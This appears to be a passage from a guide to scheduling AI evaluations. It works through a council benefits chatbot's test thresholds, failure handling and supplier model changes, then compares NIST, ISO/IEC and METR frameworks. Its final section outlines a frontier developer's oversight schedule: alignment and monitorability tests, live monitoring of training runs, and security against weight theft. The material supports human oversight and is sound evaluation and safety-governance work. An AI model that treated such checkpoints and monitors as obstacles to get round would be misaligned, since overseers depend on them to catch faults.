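
| Stage | Owner | Decider | If the test fails | Record kept | Approval expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Project manager | Head of benefits | Try one more supplier, then stop | Model names, answers and grades | After six months |
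| Prototype | Developer | Head of benefits | Repair it, or drop the weakest subjects | Instructions, documents, answers and grades | When the instructions change |
| Integration | Developer | Head of benefits, with a veto for the security officer | Disconnect the booking tool and repair it | Attack scripts and tool logs | When the assistant gets a new tool or permission |
| Pilot | Project manager | Head of benefits | Repair it and run the pilot for four more weeks | Draft answers and officers' corrections | After three months |
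| Launch | Project manager | Head of benefits | Keep officers' approval, repair and retest once, then stop | All 600 answers, both sets of grades and the signed decision | After six months, or when the model changes |
| Monthly operation | Benefits team leader | Head of benefits | Switch to a search page | Conversations, grades and corrections sent | After a month |
| Supplier update | Developer | Head of benefits | Switch to a search page | As for launch | As for launch |
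| Retirement | Project manager | Head of benefits | Keep the assistant running until the replacement works | Past conversations, until the last appeal deadline has passed | Doesn't expire |

The early thresholds are loose because nobody outside the council relies on the answers yet. During the pilot, an officer sees each answer before it goes out, which protects people while the council learns what they ask.

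If the monthly reviews find one seriously wrong answer, it leads to an investigation, and a second within six months takes the assistant offline. An assistant with a true serious error rate of 0.1 percent has about a 12 percent chance of reaching two in six months, while one with a rate of 1 percent has a 98 percent chance. If the reviews find no serious errors in six months and the system hasn't changed much, the council can use those 600 new cases to renew the approval without another full test.

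### Two failures at launch

In the launch test, officers find two seriously wrong answers. The assistant told a pensioner that she had too much in savings, because it had used the limit for people of working age. It also told a tenant to wait for his annual review before reporting a pay rise.

The assistant fails the test, and officers keep approving its answers. The project manager points out that two failures in 600 is 0.33 percent, which is below the 0.5 percent limit. But the true rate could be just over 1 percent, so the council can't be confident that it is below the limit.

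Someone then suggests grading another 660 cases. If the council had planned to grade 1,260 cases from the start, it could have allowed two failures. But if it extends the test only after seeing failures, an assistant right at the limit has about an 8 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. Grading more cases also wouldn't fix either fault.

The team repairs them instead. The guidance had listed both savings limits in one table, so the team puts them on separate pages. It also changes the instructions so that the assistant gives the reporting deadline and offers a call whenever someone's income has changed. The council then tests the repaired version on 600 new cases, because the team has seen the old ones. This costs another £3,600 and takes three more weeks.

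An assistant right at the limit has almost a 10 percent chance of passing at least one of two tests by luck. To keep that chance at 5 percent, the council would have needed about 740 cases in each test.

The 600-case test also often fails good assistants. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1 percent, one-fifth of the limit, has a 45 percent chance of failing it and a 20 percent chance of failing it twice. The same assistant would fail the 1,260-case test only 13 percent of the time. The larger test costs £7,560, but it would probably have been the better choice if the council could afford it.

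### Two weeks' notice from the supplier

Suppose the repaired assistant passes and goes live. Four months later, the supplier announces that it will replace the model in two weeks. The council has ten working days for a test that takes fifteen. It needs one day to run the test and another to decide, which leaves eight days for grading. Two officers, who can each spare four hours a day, can grade only 320 cases in that time. If they found no failures, the council could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.9 percent.

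On the first day, the developer runs the 150 prototype questions on both models. This would catch a large fault, such as the new model ignoring the council's documents. The head of benefits then borrows two more officers, so four people can grade all 600 cases in seven and a half days. They can start at once because the council already has a reserve set that nobody working on the assistant has seen.

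This plan leaves no time for repairs. If officers find a seriously wrong answer, the council switches the assistant to a search page on the tenth day. The page shows people the relevant guidance and offers them a call, but doesn't write answers. The council can't go back to approving every answer, as it did in the pilot, because 3,000 conversations a month at ten minutes each would take 500 hours.

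The update also means that the borrowed officers fall behind on claims and someone has to prepare a new reserve set. The four months of clean monthly reviews no longer count toward renewing the approval, because they describe the old model. If the council had budgeted for one update a year, a second would cost another £3,600.

A better contract would prevent much of this. The council could ask for 60 days' notice of any change and the right to stay on a named version during that period. It still has to run its fixed questions daily to detect drift, in case the supplier changes something without telling anyone.

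### Choosing between a light test and a full assessment

The council should consider whether it could undo the harm from a possible mistake, as well as how severe the mistake would be and how much of the system the change affects. Severity and reversibility determine how strong the evidence must be, and the reach of the change determines how many subjects the test must cover.

| Change | Harm if it goes wrong | Can the council undo it? | What the change affects | Test |
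|---|---|---|---|---|
| New office opening hours | Low | Mostly | One page | 5 automated questions |
| New appeal deadline | High | Rarely | One subject | 150 questions about appeals, with an automated check of the date |
| Friendlier wording in the instructions | Could be high, but unlikely | Rarely | Possibly every answer | 150 automated questions covering every subject |
| New model from the supplier | High | Rarely | Every answer | Full assessment with 600 cases |

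Reversibility here means whether the council can undo the harm, rather than the change. A developer can restore yesterday's instructions in a minute, but someone who followed a wrong answer may already have missed a deadline. The council can make more mistakes reversible by letting people leave an email address. If officers find a wrong answer within a few days, they can write to everyone who received it and left an address.

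The supplier may argue that the new model is similar enough to the old one to need only a light test. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025), a sample policy for a developer of advanced models, allows lighter tests if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has passed a full assessment. The new model must bring no new kinds of risk, score no higher on tests of relevant abilities, and have no other changes likely to increase the risk. The developer also needs a good view of the older model's design, abilities and safeguards. The council doesn't have that view of its supplier's models, so it can't confidently make this argument itself.

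American bank examiners have a similar way of matching controls to risk. A framework from the OCC (2026), a federal bank regulator, includes an illustrative method for sorting banks' uses of advanced AI into risk tiers.

### Cutting the schedule for a small team

The example takes 244 hours of officers' time before launch, even if the assistant passes every test the first time, and another 20 hours a month after that. A smaller council might not have that much time.

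The council can cut testing most effectively by giving the assistant less to do. If the assistant only finds forms, links to guidance and books calls, it has far fewer ways to give seriously wrong advice. The council can then run a much smaller launch test, because it no longer has to grade advice on savings, income and appeals.

The council can also have one officer grade each answer instead of two. Suppose a single officer notices 80 percent of serious errors. The council then needs 750 cases without a detected failure to support the same claim, but grading them takes 75 hours instead of 120. To check the 80 percent figure, it can mix in 50 answers that it knows are wrong and count how many the officer catches, which adds five hours.

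A team that can run only 300 cases should report that it has shown a rate below 1 percent. It can then decide whether 1 percent is acceptable for this use. That is much better than keeping the 0.5 percent limit with a test too small to support it.

The team should keep the parts of the schedule that take almost no work: a threshold set beforehand, an action it can realistically take if the system fails, an expiry date, and a decider who isn't responsible for the launch date. In a team of two, the decider could be a manager from another department who spends an hour reading the results.

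METR's template for developers whose models trail the leading ones saves work in a similar way. Once a model crosses a set score on inexpensive benchmarks, the developer runs a full evaluation whenever effective compute has grown fourfold since the last one, and at least every six months. Even before a model crosses that score, an outside auditor sees the benchmark scores and forecasts every three to six months. The developer avoids most of the expensive tests while its models are weak, but has already agreed when to start them.

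### What published guidance says about timing

Teams can find plenty of published guidance on what to put in a schedule but very little on how often to test. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. ISO/IEC 42001, formally ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), is an international standard for managing AI in organizations of any size. Accredited bodies certify organizations that meet it, and the European standards body CEN approved it without changes in March 2026.

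#### Intervals

According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organizations should test AI systems before deployment and "regularly while in operation". They decide for themselves how often to review their risk management. The *Measure* chapter of NIST's accompanying playbook suggests that organizations document "an appropriate interval" for checking that a system is still accurate, but doesn't specify one.

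The ISO/IEC (2023) standard requires risk assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur". It also requires internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals, but doesn't specify how long any of these intervals should be. A NIST document that maps the agency's framework to the standard links the framework's item on review frequency to the standard's clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, none of which gives a specific interval.

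Guidance this general can reasonably leave the interval open, because it has to cover both a spam filter and a system that advises people about their rent. But a council that planned a review every five years could argue that it had met the wording, and an auditor who objected would have no number to cite. The council has to set its own interval based on how quickly the system changes and how much harm a fault could do before the next test.

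The November 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is much more specific. It calls for light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each post-training phase, and before the developer gives a model to new teams, adds tools, or uses it for significant internal operations. Full assessments come before market release, after material changes, and at least every six months for the most capable models on the market. The six-month rule, which was not in the August text, has the same three exceptions as the EU code on which METR based much of the framework.

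However, METR leaves a blank where the developer should justify its trigger points. The framework gives no reason for choosing twofold over threefold, so a developer that copies the numbers still has to justify them. METR also says that the example doesn't represent its recommendations and that it doesn't believe the measures reduce risks to acceptable levels.

#### The other entries in a row

NIST and ISO/IEC are more useful for the rest of the schedule. When an organization plans how to meet its AI objectives, ISO/IEC require it to determine what it will do, what resources it will need, who will be responsible, when it will finish and how it will evaluate the results. That covers about half the entries in each row of the schedule. The standard's implementation guidance adds acceptable error rates, release criteria and sign-offs, but organizations don't have to follow it or explain why they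 haven't.

NIST asks organizations to determine whether development or deployment should proceed. It also recommends involving reviewers who didn't build the system, making someone responsible for switching it off if it misbehaves, and planning how to retire it safely. For high-risk systems from other companies, organizations should have a contingency plan, such as the council's search page.

The comparison also reveals two gaps in the council's schedule. First, NIST asks organizations to record the risks they won't measure. The council doesn't test whether people find the assistant so confusing that they give up claiming, and it should record this in the schedule. Second, nobody checks that staff are following the schedule. To meet ISO/IEC's requirement for internal audits, the council could have someone from outside the benefits department check the records once a year. They might find,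 for instance, that nobody had graded any conversations since July.

NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterward. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which affects when to test.

### What a developer of the most capable models would add

A developer of the most capable models needs rows in its schedule for stages that the council never sees. The table combines METR's example with rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU code.

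| Stage or trigger point | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Whether security will be strong enough for the planned model | Forecast of its abilities and a test of the security |
| Every doubling of effective compute | Whether training may continue under the current protections | Light automated tests |
| Before and during a reinforcement learning run | Whether the run may start or continue | Safety case, dissenting report and live monitoring |
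| After each post-training phase | Whether the model needs a full assessment | Light tests of capability and tendencies |
| Before staff use | Whether the model may leave the sandbox | Alignment and monitorability tests, during a fixed waiting period |
| New team, tool or major internal operation | Whether to grant the access | Light tests with the new access in place |
| Before release | Who may use the model, and with what safeguards | Full assessment, with at least 20 business days for outside evaluators |
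| Every six months after release | Whether the approval still holds | New full assessment |

The developer also has to prepare for some failures before they occur. If the council's assistant fails its launch test, officers keep approving its answers, and if it fails a later test, the council can switch it to a search page. But if someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't get them back, so METR ties protections to the stage at which the developer needs them. In METR's example, a model reaches the danger level for cyberattacks when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing a model that reaches this level, the developer must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the developer must verify the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities.

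To meet the first of these deadlines, the developer has to forecast when a model will reach the danger level. METR's example leaves space for such forecasts, but its risk assessment of a model begins only when pre-training starts. That could be too late to improve security, so the schedule should start at the planning stage.

METR's example requires at least one danger level beyond what the company's current models can do. A company whose models have already passed the eight-hour level therefore has to define a higher one.

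The developer also needs to decide in advance what happens if nobody finishes a test. METR's template for less advanced developers gives the company four weeks from the start of a full evaluation to confirm that its security matches the model's abilities. If the company can't confirm this in time, it halts frontier development until it can.

METR's triggers would still miss changes during reinforcement learning, because a model can change a great deal between the start and end of a phase without much added compute. A developer should therefore test checkpoints at fixed intervals during each run, perhaps weekly, and give someone the authority to stop the run the same day.
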